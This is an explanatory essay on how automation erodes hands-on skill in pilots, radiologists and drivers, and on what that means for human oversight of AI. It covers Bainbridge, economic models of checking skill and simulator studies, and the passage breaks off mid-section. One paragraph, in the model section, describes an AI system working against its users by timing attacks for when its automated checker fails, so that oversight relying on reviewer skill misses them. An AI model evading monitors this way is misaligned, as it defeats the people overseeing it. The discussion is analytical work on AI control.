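# Who keeps hands-on competence after automation, and whether it matters for overseeing AI

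## Hands-on skill, automation and the kinds of oversight

Hands-on competence is the ability to do a task to a working standard without the automation that normally does it. Autopilots, image-reading software and driver-assistance systems now do much of what pilots, radiologists and drivers once did by hand, so those people spend more of their time monitoring. Since at least the early 1980s, researchers have argued that monitoring erodes the skill a person would need if the machine failed. The argument now matters well beyond cockpits and control rooms because human oversight is the usual safeguard proposed for artificial intelligence, and European law requires it for high-risk AI systems.

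A flight in Colorado on 20 December 2025 shows what such a person's position can be like. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, was climbing out of Aspen with only its two pilots on board when the cabin lost pressure at 23,000 feet. By the operator's account in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025), the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once, and the aircraft's emergency systems engaged automatically. One of those systems, Garmin's Autoland, can choose an airport, fly there and land. Garmin built it for flights on which the pilot can no longer fly. Both pilots were still able to fly, but they let Autoland keep control, which the operator called "conservative judgment" in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. According to FLYING Magazine's *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, flying conditions were complex, and the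 pilots preferred to monitor the system rather than disengage it. The aircraft landed safely.

During that descent, two pilots who had trained to land an aircraft supervised a machine that was landing it. Switching the machine off would have helped only if they could fly the approach themselves. It is less obvious whether they also needed that ability to judge how well the machine was flying.

### What the skill consists of, and how it goes missing

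Hands-on competence combines motor skill, perceptual skill and reasoning, which need not decay together. Motor skill is control of movement and timing, such as holding an aircraft on its glide path in gusty wind. Perceptual skill is noticing what matters, such as a faint density on a mammogram or a cyclist half hidden by a van. Reasoning includes knowing how the aircraft, patient or traffic is likely to behave next and working out how to respond. Reading an X-ray takes almost no motor skill, while driving takes a lot of motor and perceptual skill but, on an ordinary day, little deliberate reasoning. Evidence that pilots have become clumsy with the controls is therefore, on its own, little help in judging whether radiologists have become worse at spotting tumours.

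Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because automation did the work on which the person would have learned it. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, use the term "upskilling inhibition" for something close to this. In their explanation, medical students and residents build skill by working under supervision on increasingly difficult cases, and they learn less from those cases if software supplies the answers. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, add "mis-skilling", in which a learner picks up a flawed skill that looks like real competence.

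The difference affects who ends up with the skill. Deskilling depends on how much people still practice, so it can affect a veteran who has moved to a monitoring job and spare a junior colleague who still does the work by hand. Practice may restore some of the lost skill. Never-skilling depends on when people entered the profession, and a refresher course is not enough for people who never learned the skill.

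Medical researchers have worried about deskilling more than they have measured it. The systematic part of Natali and colleagues' review included 22 works, mostly interviews, conceptual reviews and opinion pieces, and they concluded that the field lacks systematic evidence on how, when and for whom AI causes deskilling. A colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Tsim and colleagues cite as their example of deskilling, is one of the exceptions.

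### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about control rooms in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. It starts with the designer who considers the human operator unreliable and tries to remove him. This designer automates everything he knows how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator checks that the automatic system is working and, when it isn't, steps in or calls someone more experienced.

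Taking over from automation is harder for someone who no longer does the job daily. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent his time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". When the readings look wrong, he also cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or he has misjudged his own correction. A long career does not prevent these problems if the person has not done the work by hand in the last weeks or months.

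The timing makes this worse, because people take over when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. Operators then ought to be more skilled and less burdened than average, but automation has made them less skilled and more burdened.

Operators who stop controlling a process by hand lose knowledge as well as manual skill. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge held that working knowledge of a plant develops only when operators use it and see the results. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does not replace that. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but an operator called by an alarm to a sudden emergency does not have that time.

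Bainbridge thought that just monitoring an automated system was no easier than taking over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens, so an automatic alarm is needed, and then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. A deeper problem arises if engineers installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and using more information than a person can. The operator then cannot check in real time that those decisions are correct, and can at best judge whether they look acceptable.

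Former manual operators watched over the automated plants of 1983. Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Such a plant would look safe for years, and its weakness would show only after the people who had once run it by hand retired. She also concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, may require the most spending on operator training, because the work itself provides so little practice.

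Much of what Bainbridge said about monitoring applies even to fully practised operators, who would also tire after half an hour and be too slow to check the computer's calculations. So people who miss a machine's error have not necessarily forgotten how to do the job. Bainbridge also thought that only some systems need a skilled person in reserve. Where stopping is simple and cheap, she wanted the plant to shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Human takeover matters most between these cases, for systems such as an aircraft in flight, which someone has to stabilise and cannot simply stop.

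The paper is an argument supported by a handful of earlier studies, and it does not measure how fast skill decays or in whom. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument with case studies from three domains and found that the ironies persisted even as technology became faster and more reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, programs that work through many steps of a task with little human direction. The user of such an agent is often also its overseer and has to approve actions that arrive faster than anyone can review them properly. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a task with an agent may never develop the expertise needed to supervise it. Their position paper draws partly on users' own reports.

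Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag, is a separate hazard from skill loss. A radiologist who can find a tumour when reading alone might overlook it when the software has marked the image as clear. Practice reading alone would not necessarily prevent that error.

### Takeover, case review and audit

"Human oversight" covers jobs that have little in common. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a multidisciplinary research seminar, distinguishes handing control to a person from detecting errors. It also separates overseeing single outputs in real time from overseeing the system as a whole. Three terms based on these distinctions are useful here.

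Takeover means that a person does the task when the automation fails or someone switches it off. The person is usually whoever is at the controls or on duty, and the time available ranges from a few seconds in a car to minutes or more in an aircraft. They need all the hands-on skills that the task involves, and they need to understand the situation at that moment.

In case review, a person checks a single machine output before or soon after it takes effect. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist correcting errors in an AI-written report on a patient. The reviewer is normally a practitioner who has minutes, sometimes less, for each check. The work seems to require perception and reasoning much more than motor skill. There is disagreement about how much it requires the ability to produce the output oneself. People can often recognise a bad translation into their own language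 without being able to translate, but it is not clear that they can recognise a bad chest X-ray report without being able to write one.

Audit means examining a system across many outputs, or after a failure, to find faults in the system itself. Engineers, statisticians, senior practitioners, regulators and accident investigators do it over days or months. An auditor who can compare thousands of outputs with the right answers may find a fault that no individual reviewer could see, even without being able to fly or read a scan. But somebody has to establish the right answers. In medicine they sometimes come from a biopsy and sometimes from expert readers, and when they come from readers, the audit still depends on those readers' hands-on competence.

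The table shows who typically does each job.

| Field | Takeover | Case review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | The pilots on board | The same pilots, checking a programmed route or approach | Manufacturers' engineers, regulators, accident investigators |
| Radiology | Radiologists who read without the software | The radiologist who signs the report | Senior radiologists, clinical safety officers, developers |
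| Driving | The driver, if the car has one | Hardly anyone, since steering and braking take effect at once | Manufacturers' engineers and regulators, working from driving records |

On the King Air, the same two people stood ready to take over and judged whether Autoland was doing well, but specialists on the ground would have dealt with a hidden fault in its software. In a car, a driver may have to take the wheel at any moment but play no part in finding out why the software keeps misreading a certain kind of junction.

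In breast screening, these jobs are now completely separate in some cases. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms on its own. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, explains that no radiologist reads those examinations, while at least one radiologist still reads every other one. The mammograms the software clears therefore no longer get routine case review. Radiologists take over a whole site at once. A monitoring system tracks equipment changes, daily performance, cancer detection and recall rates, and, according to Vara, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists when the figures leave set limits.

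Vara likens this to an autopilot, with experienced pilots taking over for takeoff, landing and critical situations. The comparison is apt, and Bainbridge's difficulty applies here too. Vara says about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. If a site went back to full human reading after some years, its radiologists would have to read every examination again, including the plainly normal ones that most of them had stopped seeing. Nobody can yet say from experience whether that gap in practice would matter. According to MedTech Dive, Vara's best-known study covered more than 460,000 women and found a higher cancer detection rate when radiologists had AI support for double reading. People were still doing the reading in that study, so it does not settle the question either.

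### How far automation has gone by the end of 2026

Airline pilots leave much of each flight to the autopilot, but airliners still carry two pilots, and ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* describes a union campaign to keep it that way. Regulators are moving in more than one direction. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Europe's aviation safety agency was working toward specific requirements for AI. The same month, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization* (Godlewski, 2026) reported that the American regulator had withdrawn permission to fly some Cessna Citation jets with one pilot.

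Most AI tools in radiology still work alongside a radiologist, and in the United States a licensed physician had to approve their findings as of late 2025, according to Medical Brief. Software that drafts whole reports is in development. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) presents evidence from the company Aidoc on one such product, which is still investigational. RSNA, the North American radiology society, described a comparison of four generative models in which the share of acceptable chest X-ray reports ranged from 28% to 67%.

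Driving varies the most of the three. Many ordinary cars can steer, brake and keep their distance, but the driver remains responsible and has to keep watching. Some designs let the driver look away until the car signals for a takeover. In several cities, taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and no one on board is responsible for taking over.

With machines doing this much of the work, who can still do it without them? If few people can, which kind of oversight suffers: takeover, case review or audit? A country's hands-on skill could easily be a poor guide to the quality of its oversight. It might have very few people who can land an aircraft by hand and still be good at finding out why its autopilots fail. Or it might have plenty of skilled radiologists but nobody in a position to notice that the software has begun to drift.

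## Models of how much checking skill survives and where it sits

In 2026 several researchers, most of them economists, published models of what happens to people's checking skill once machines do most of the checking. Such models can show what would have to be true for lost practice to weaken oversight, and when it should matter whether a few people or many have the remaining skill. They cannot measure how much skill pilots or radiologists have lost.

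*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) deals with oversight most directly. It models an organisation whose staff review work, such as software changes, with help from an automated checker. Sometimes the checker is unavailable, or the work changes so much that the checker no longer covers it. Staff then have to take over, which in this model means continuing to review the work and finding errors without the checker. Their verification capacity is their measured ability to detect a specified kind of error without it.

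### Measuring how well people catch errors

The share of errors that people catch is not a good enough measure, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch them all. The sensitivity index, d', also takes false alarms into account:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real errors the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases the reviewer flags. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.282 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who flags 50 percent of the errors and 5 percent of the sound cases has a d' of z(50%) − z(5%), which is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. A reviewer who flags 5 percent of both has a d' of zero and does no better than guessing.

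In the model, each case gives the reviewer some evidence, which points more strongly to an error when there is one, but random noise blurs it. The index is the average difference between faulty and sound cases, divided by the size of the noise. Independent pieces of evidence reduce noise in the way repeated measurements do. Four equally good measurements, taken together, halve the noise, which doubles d' and quadruples its square. It is therefore the square of d' that adds up across independent sources:

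d'² = baseline evidence + K + the checker's contribution

The baseline is what people without special training could tell from the case, and K is what trained human skill adds. When the checker fails completely, the last term drops to zero.

One organisation in Gan and Gan's illustration catches 91.1 percent of errors with its checker and 50.0 percent without it, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate in both cases. Its d' is 2.993 with the checker and 1.645 without. Squaring these gives 8.96 and 2.71, so the checker contributes 6.25. The remaining 2.71 consists of a baseline of 0.25 and human skill (K) of 2.46. To catch 90 percent of errors unaided at the same false-alarm rate, the staff would need a d' of about 2.93 (1.282 + 1.645), which corresponds to a K of 8.31, more than three times what they have.

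A real organisation could estimate these quantities by testing the same people with and without the checker, and the checker alone, on new cases with known answers. If people with the checker do worse than the sum predicts, they may be deferring to it (automation bias), or the two sources may overlap. Such tests need to be large. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d' is about 0.25, which is small enough to show that the organisation above is far from a 90 percent target but too large to detect the skill it would lose in a single period without practice.

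### Why a better checker can leave people worse at checking

Extra evidence adds little when reviewers already catch most errors. Suppose training raises K from 1 to 2, with false alarms held at 5 percent. By the formula, detection rises by about 14 percentage points for people with no checker, about 9 points with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, and only 0.2 points with a strong one that contributes 16.

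An organisation that weighs the cost of practice against the harm from missed errors will therefore pay for less practice as its checker improves. In the main version of the model, this happens even though managers foresee the loss of skill and bear all the harm from missed errors. They let much of the skill go because it is worth so little while the checker works.

Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in the quality of their checker. They chose the settings to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any workplace. For example, they assumed that skill falls by 15 percent in each period without practice or training, where a period has no fixed length. All the figures below come from this simulation.

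| Checker's contribution to d'² | Routine work kept for practice | Human skill K | Errors caught with checker | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | All | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | None | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker catches almost everything until the checker fails. It then catches 21.5 percent, not much more than the 12.6 percent that people without special training would catch. Most of the damage comes early because the organisation starts retraining at once, and after ten periods it is only about 6 points behind the one with the weakest checker.

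Over a long simulated history, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors, 8.8 percent compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the weakest. During interruptions the order reverses, and the organisation with the best checker misses 41.3 percent against 23.0 percent. Which matters more depends on how much harm missed errors would do during an interruption. A publisher might accept a few bad weeks, but an airline could not. An organisation can also miss fewer errors during an interruption by flagging more cases. If the one with the best checker were willing to hold up 20 percent of sound cases instead of 5, it would catch 50.6 percent of errors at the start of an interruption.

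Incentives can make the loss worse. If an organisation with the middle checker bears only 30 percent of the harm from its errors, it keeps a K of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and it catches 23 percent of errors instead of 50 percent when the checker fails.

These averages assume that errors are as common during an interruption as at other times, which may be wrong if the errors come from an AI system working against its users. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use such systems safely, have proposed that people review a small number of suspicious outputs. Gan and Gan point out that these proposals assume the review always reveals an attack. If detecting an attack depends on the reviewers' skill, safety can decline while the monitoring software and the review budget stay the same. A system that could choose when to attack would do so just as the checker failed. Catching 99 percent of attempts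 at that point would take a K of 15.5 at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, about six times the middle organisation's K. The model does not cover a system that also chooses which kinds of error to make.

A better checker does not always make skill less valuable. That result depends on diminishing returns to evidence, which are guaranteed only if the allowed false-alarm rate is above 2.28 percent. Under a stricter limit, reviewers with little evidence flag almost nothing, because few cases look suspicious enough. More evidence from one source can then make evidence from the other more useful, so a better checker can raise the value of skill. With a 1 percent limit, this happens while reviewers catch between 3.9 and 28.5 percent of errors. Even under a strict limit, a better checker makes skill less valuable if untrained people can catch at least half of the errors with the working checker.

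The claim can also fail if some tools are useful mainly to experts, such as software that produces measurements only a specialist can interpret. Skill and software are then no longer separate sources whose contributions can be added. If so, a software checker would add more to d'² for skilled people than for unskilled ones.

Gan and Gan cite studies of pilots and colonoscopy clinics in which people did worse without automation after using it routinely, but accept that none isolates this mechanism. They propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and repeatedly testing everyone without it.

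### Training that starts after the failure

A promise to retrain people when the checker fails does not improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect. In an example from Gan and Gan, K must be at least 1, people lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and new training first counts four periods after the failure. The organisation has to make one decision immediately and one in each of the next three periods, all with the skill it already has.

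If it starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729. Only the first decision meets the requirement. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it needs a starting stock K₀ such that

K₀ × 0.9³ ≥ 1, so K₀ ≥ 1/0.729 ≈ 1.372

More generally, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to take effect, the organisation needs to start with its normal requirement divided by q to the power L − 1. The extra 37 percent in the example is a skill reserve, and the reserve needed grows quickly with the delay. If training in the example took ten periods, the organisation would need to start with about 2.58 times its normal requirement.

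The loss rate here is also hypothetical. A smaller reserve would be enough if trainees were about to qualify, if qualified help could come from elsewhere, or if people regained their skill by doing the work by hand during the interruption. Rules on recent practice for reactor operators and airline pilots have a similar purpose, but they are based on shifts and landings, not errors caught. The delay would matter if a breast-screening site went back from Vara's software to full human reading, because its radiologists could not retrain first.

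### One expert site or ten partly skilled ones

Gan and Gan follow one organisation at a time, so their results do not show whether it is better to concentrate skill in one place or spread it out. In an invented example that extends their formula to this question, ten hospital sites use the same checking software, which has just failed. Each site has a baseline d'² of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The sites' total K is 8.31, which is exactly enough for one site to catch 90 percent of errors unaided if that site has all of it.

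If one site has all of that skill, it catches 90 percent of errors and each of the other nine catches 12.6 percent, for an average of about 20 percent. If every site instead has a K of 0.831, each has a d' of about 1.04 and catches about 27 percent. Spreading the skill raises the average because the first units of skill help most, but the sites still miss nearly three errors in four. With a 1 percent false-alarm limit, each added unit of skill no longer always helps less than the one before, and concentrating the skill gives a slightly higher average, 10.3 percent against 9.9.

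Suppose the software has a fault that affects every site, such as misreading images from a new type of scanner. Noticing the pattern then matters more than catching as many individual errors as possible. Each site sees five cases of the fault and suspects the software if it flags at least four of them. The expert site suspects the software about 92 percent of the time (5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵), and a site with spread skill about 2 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of ten sites with spread skill suspects it is still only about 20 percent.

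This suggests the hypothesis that concentrating skill harms local takeover more than the audit of a shared fault. When the checker fails, patients at nine of the ten sites depend on people who catch about one error in eight. But one good site may be enough to find out what is wrong with software that all ten use.

For that to work, the experts have to see the relevant cases, which they won't if their hospital never bought the new scanner. Their judgement also has to be independent of the software. Experts who learned from the same mislabelled images as the software might miss all five cases together, and the 92 percent figure would be far too high. Whoever can correct the software also has to listen to them. In the example, a unit of skill costs the same everywhere, but in Gan and Gan's own illustration, training costs more per unit as an organisation does more of it at once, which would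 favour spreading training across organisations.

Sites with spread skill could make up for much of their weakness by pooling reports. Ten sites with five cases each have 50 cases in total. They would flag about 14 on average if the fault were real, but only two or three if all the cases were sound. A central office that treated eight or more flags as a warning would detect the fault about 98 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about 0.3 percent of the time. No site would need an expert, but somebody would have to collect the reports and realise that the 50 cases belong together. Pooling would not help much if the same misleading feature fooled everyone.

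An outside observer might find it hard to tell how the skill is arranged. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases would easily identify the expert site (d' of 2.93) but could not reliably distinguish a site with a d' of 1.04 from an untrained one with a d' of 0.5.

### Where the next experts come from

The ten sites have a fixed amount of skill divided among them. Over a career, that amount also depends on whether newcomers learn what retiring workers know.

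Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models people who spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Novices work beside an expert to learn tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that is hard to write down. Each novice ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Since one expert can take on several novices, the best experts' methods spread. The weakest experts attract no novices and stop producing.

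If machines then take over some of the routine tasks that novices do, leading experts each need fewer novices. In the version of the model that Ide concentrates on, the novices they no longer need still find work, but with less skilled experts. They learn less there and later become weaker mentors themselves. A profession could therefore keep all its entry-level jobs and still pass on its skill less well. In radiology, for example, the number of trainees might stay the same while fewer of them work beside the best readers.

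The growth rate in the model depends on the number of novices per working expert. Skill and output eventually grow each generation by a factor of that number raised to the power θ, which measures how common exceptional experts are. In one of Ide's examples, which uses illustrative values, θ is 0.5 and automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2, so growth falls from about 30 percent per generation to about 10 percent. Output jumps by roughly 68 percent when firms adopt the machines, but after three generations it is slightly below what it would have been without them. The model concerns slower improvement more than outright loss. Because the relative gaps between experts stay the same, it does not predict that skill becomes more concentrated.

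All of this assumes that people learn mainly from the expert they work for, and that an expert can supervise only so much work. If machines saved experts much of their supervision time, each expert could run more projects and take on more novices in total, and skill would spread faster. Technology that created new tasks for novices would also spread skill faster. Automating routine tasks that teach nothing would not harm learning. Ide also notes that AI might teach some tacit knowledge directly, which would weaken the first assumption.

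Data on early-career jobs are consistent with some displacement. Ide cites Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16 percent relative decline in early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no matching decline for senior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms adopting generative AI reduced junior employment by 9 percent relative to other firms. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) reports that the largest technology companies hired 25 percent fewer new graduates in 2024 than in 2023.

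Other findings are less worrying. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found employment and wage gains for younger workers, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the study's data may not be detailed enough. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found widespread use of chatbots but little measurable effect on earnings. As Ide acknowledges, the evidence does not yet follow displaced juniors to their next jobs, so it cannot show whether they found worse mentors. It also does not measure their skill. Because it concerns work exposed to generative AI, it is weak evidence about flying or driving.

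In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, juniors lose the practice itself, not just the best teachers. The paper treats human experience, S, as a stock that people build up and lose:

change in S = δ × education^γ × (routine work + σ × simulated practice)^(1−γ) − d × S

Here γ is the importance of theory relative to practice, σ is how realistic the simulation is, from 0 to 1, d is the rate at which experience fades, and δ sets the speed of learning. The model multiplies education by practice, so no amount of teaching can make up for having no practice at all. If theory and practice matter equally (γ = 0.5), cutting practice to a quarter halves the flow of new experience.

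Catalini and colleagues describe a "missing junior loop", in which firms automate the routine work that juniors used to learn from and later lack people who can check the machines. Meanwhile, the remaining experts correct the machines' output, and those corrections become the data used to train their replacements.

These models all assume that people learn to check by doing routine work. Simulation could replace that work if it were realistic enough and someone paid for the time. At a σ of 0.5, two hours in a simulator would teach as much as one hour on the job. Catalini and colleagues see a limit to this, because engineers can also automate any task they can simulate perfectly. That seems a minor objection for pilots, since simulator practice is largely meant to keep them able to do things a machine already does. The argument that checking skill depends on routine work is also weaker wherever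 checking is much easier than doing. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which people can check without understanding how a machine found them.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the best checkers to be concentrated in a few places. If experts' pay rises faster than their checking speed, only organisations with a lot to lose from errors will hire them. The top experts may then gather in a handful of firms rich enough to insure the results of automated work. This resembles the single expert site, except that these experts look at the cases their clients pay for, so they could miss a fault that mostly harms people outside those firms. The paper sketches this outcome without fully deriving it. It also warns against filling the gap by having one AI system check another, because both may miss the same errors. More work would then appear checked while more errors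 got through.

Employers might let all this happen even if they saw it coming. *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons* (Lovett, 2026) compares a profession's expertise to a shared pasture. An employer that cuts a junior post keeps the whole saving, but every employer in the profession shares the later shortage of experts. Until then, the employer can hire people others trained. Employers that keep training pay the cost and may lose their trainees to competitors. The damage is hard to see because today's experts keep doing good work for years, as in Bainbridge's automated plants.

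Lovett expects this only if AI takes over the tasks on which beginners learn, the skills are hard to learn outside the job, and employers draw on a common pool of experts. Nursing and the building trades are less vulnerable because beginners learn them through physical work. Lovett also argues for examining individual occupations rather than the national economy. By these tests, the theory fits radiology much better than private driving, where no employer trains the driver.

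The problem would shrink if employers could keep the people they trained, or if a profession required everyone to contribute to training. Lovett cites Elinor Ostrom's research on communities that have managed shared resources successfully. Lovett presents the loss of expertise as a prediction, not as something already observed across a profession. The theory also assumes that AI will continue to need human oversight and that good oversight requires deep knowledge of the field. The second assumption may well be true for reviewing a single chest X-ray, but it is less obviously true for finding a fault in the statistics of a million X-rays.

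Skill may also disappear because customers stop rewarding it. In Cao's model, buyers inspect work only if inspection is reliable enough, and the difference in quality large enough, to justify the cost. Otherwise they pay the same for careful human work and cheap machine output, and people who spent years learning leave the market. Cao places clinical medicine among the fields where checking remains intact, because the consequences of mistakes are so serious. Checking is weaker in academic publishing. Cao cites a report that examined 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found invented references in at least 50. Three to five expert reviewers per paper had missed them. The reviewers were able to look up references, but checking every one in every paper would have taken too long.

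### What voters understand

Correcting a faulty system sometimes requires a change in the law, and then what voters and politicians understand matters. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) models how people's jobs affect their judgement of public policy in general, not only AI policy.

In Bonomi's model, everyone has the same amount of knowledge, divided among fields according to what their job requires. An issue can require knowledge of several fields, and a person's understanding of it is limited by the one they know least. At a port, for example, a customs specialist can judge a new inspection rule, but judging an expansion also requires knowledge of berths and inland transport. Coordinators, who make the different parts of the port work together, understand such an issue better. Voters with more understanding respond more to the quality of a policy, so candidates put more effort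 into designing good ones. If everyone gains equally from a good policy, that effort depends only on voters' average understanding, not on how evenly it is spread among them.

AI's effect depends on whose work it automates. In one of Bonomi's examples, with three equally important fields, 48 percent of workers know one field, 36 percent combine two, and 16 percent combine all three. Suppose AI automates half of the single-field specialists' work and everyone who loses a job moves into one of the remaining ones. By Bonomi's formula, the share who know all three fields rises from 16 to 21 percent. If AI instead automates half of the work of the coordinators who combine all three fields, the share falls to about 9 percent. Firms have no reason to consider this effect, because they automate whatever saves the most labour.

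The model depends on people using knowledge from their jobs when they vote, and the evidence for this is modest. In a Dutch survey, the same person answered questions on family policy slightly more accurately when the questions were closer to the knowledge their job required. Accuracy was 1.63 percentage points higher for a typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in closeness, and the average score was 49 percent. In a European Central Bank survey, people scored 2.57 points higher on knowledge of inflation and the bank's role for each of two duties they had at work, supervising a team and helping with strategy. When Bonomi compared the same workers in different years, the difference fell to 1.30 points. Neither survey shows that the job caused the knowledge, or that the knowledge changed a vote. If schools and news media supplied the knowledge that people's jobs did not, automation would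 matter much less for elections.

Bonomi also gives a reason why experts might keep quiet. When a policy mainly decides which groups receive public money, a well-informed group can lose by sharing even a free and verifiable analysis, because other groups would use it to claim more of the spending. The ten-site example assumed that the expert site would report the fault it found. If the sites competed for patients or funding, it might protect its own patients without telling the other nine sites.

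## Simulator tests of pilots and drivers without automation

Gan and Gan had to assume a rate at which their reviewers lost skill. To measure that rate in real people, researchers have to switch the automation off and grade how they perform. They have done this mostly with airline pilots, because a good simulator reproduces an airliner closely and nobody gets hurt if the pilot fails. Most of the important tests took place between about 2005 and 2014. They usually compare pilots with one another on a single occasion, so they show who flies well by hand more clearly than how much skill anyone has lost.

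What these tests measure depends on which equipment the researchers turned off. An autopilot moves the controls, while a flight director calculates which way to steer and displays it so that the pilot can follow by hand. Flying on "raw data" means using neither and working from the basic instruments. A pilot who hand-flies with the flight director on therefore practises the movements but does much less of the thinking.

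### Steady hands, weaker navigation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots were paid volunteers who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Over about five hours, they flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (breaking off the landing and climbing away) at Memphis, where most of them had never flown. A copilot working with the researchers did routine tasks on request but offered no advice.

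The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or when the needle showing course deviation reached the end of its scale. During the arrival, pilots missed 8 percent of speed assignments with the automation on, 23 percent when hand-flying with the flight director and 15 percent when hand-flying on raw data. They missed 2, 10 and 10 percent of altitude assignments in the same three conditions. They almost never made a course error. The missed approach was harder, and in one of the two hand-flying conditions pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

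Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' control skills were a little rusty but largely intact, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with all the aids off. The differences during the arrival were not statistically significant, but a test with so few pilots can easily miss a real difference, and a rise from 8 to 23 percent would be a large one.

Navigation went much worse. The pilots had to use radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which stores the route and works through it step by step. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practised it. All but one could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misplaced the point for breaking off the approach by at least two nautical miles, three went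 below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of the navigation errors.

The researchers also fed the pilots false instrument readings and secretly disabled the system that would have warned them. The pilots nearly always said that something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five of the 16 did not check the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times. The pilots would have done well if they had only needed to raise an alarm, but to take over successfully they also had to work out which instruments to believe.

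Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that still navigated by hand, so the difficulty of the tasks may explain some of the errors. A much older experiment, which they recount, supports their interpretation. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept their well-learned control skills but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

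Pilots might keep their skills by following along mentally while the computer navigates. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked Casner's pilots what they were thinking about. Their minds were off the flight 20 percent of the time with the automation on and about 7 percent of the time on raw data. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (a correlation of 0.76). Attentive monitoring may preserve skill, but weaker pilots may also just be less attentive, and a single test of 16 pilots can't show which explanation is right.

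They also cannot show how fast skill fades. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov (2025) says Casner and colleagues found that cognitive skills declined by about 30 percent over four months, and uses that figure to calculate how often pilots should train. But their 2014 paper reports no such rate.

### Recent landings and career hours

Casner's pilots all flew the same long-range aircraft, so their results are little help in telling which pilots keep their skill. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from one airline, ranging from newly trained first officers to training captains with close to 18,000 hours. Each flew an approach in cloud with a crosswind, one engine shut down, and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, and then had to climb away because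 the runway never came into view. Examiners judged that 78 percent flew to the standard the airline wanted and that the rest were tolerable but limited. A second examiner independently scored 16 of the flights and agreed with the first on 15.

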